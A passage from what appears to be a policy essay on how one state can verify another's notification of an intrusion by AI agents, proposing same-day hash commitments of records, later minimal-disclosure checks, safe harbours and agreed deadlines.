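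2. **Commitment the same day.** The developer turns off automatic deletion, seals its records and deposits their hash with State B or an outside timestamping service.
3. **Checks within weeks.** The two governments choose the most important claims and test them by methods that reveal as little as possible.

The commitment is very useful to State B and places very little burden on an honest reporter. State B should not show its own logs to State A until it has the hash. A government that wants to disguise an attack then has to choose a set of records before it knows what the victims recorded. It could still commit to false records, and State B might not notice if they happened to agree with its own evidence.

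Refusing to commit would also reveal more than refusing to open the logs, because even honest governments often cannot open their logs. Suppose 10% of notifications like State A's conceal an attack. If 95% of honest reporters would deposit a hash the same day but only half of the dishonest ones would, a refusal raises the chance of a concealed attack from 10% to about 53%. A deposit lowers it to about 6%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but any requirement that is easy for an honest reporter to meet has this effect.

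GovAI's recommendations would support the first two stages. The brief recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and it suggests trying *safe harbours*, which offer legal protection in return for candid, early reports. Such a rule could protect companies that make honest mistakes in a first notification, but not those that lie or delete records. Companies would have less reason to wait for their lawyers before warning anyone.

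Supporters of a purely voluntary channel could object that a same-day hash is the kind of commitment they wanted to avoid. Practice might make it more acceptable. Elmgren and Koh want the two governments to use the channel regularly between emergencies. The governments could use these exchanges to hash harmless test records and later reveal them, so that both sides would know the procedure before a crisis.

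State A could deposit a hash and then postpone the checks indefinitely, so the governments should agree in advance on a deadline, after which State B may publicly describe the remaining claims as unchecked. If the agents belonged to a military programme, State A's secrecy laws might rule out the third stage. State B could still use the notification to warn its hospitals, but it should not accept on State A's word alone that the intrusion was an accident.
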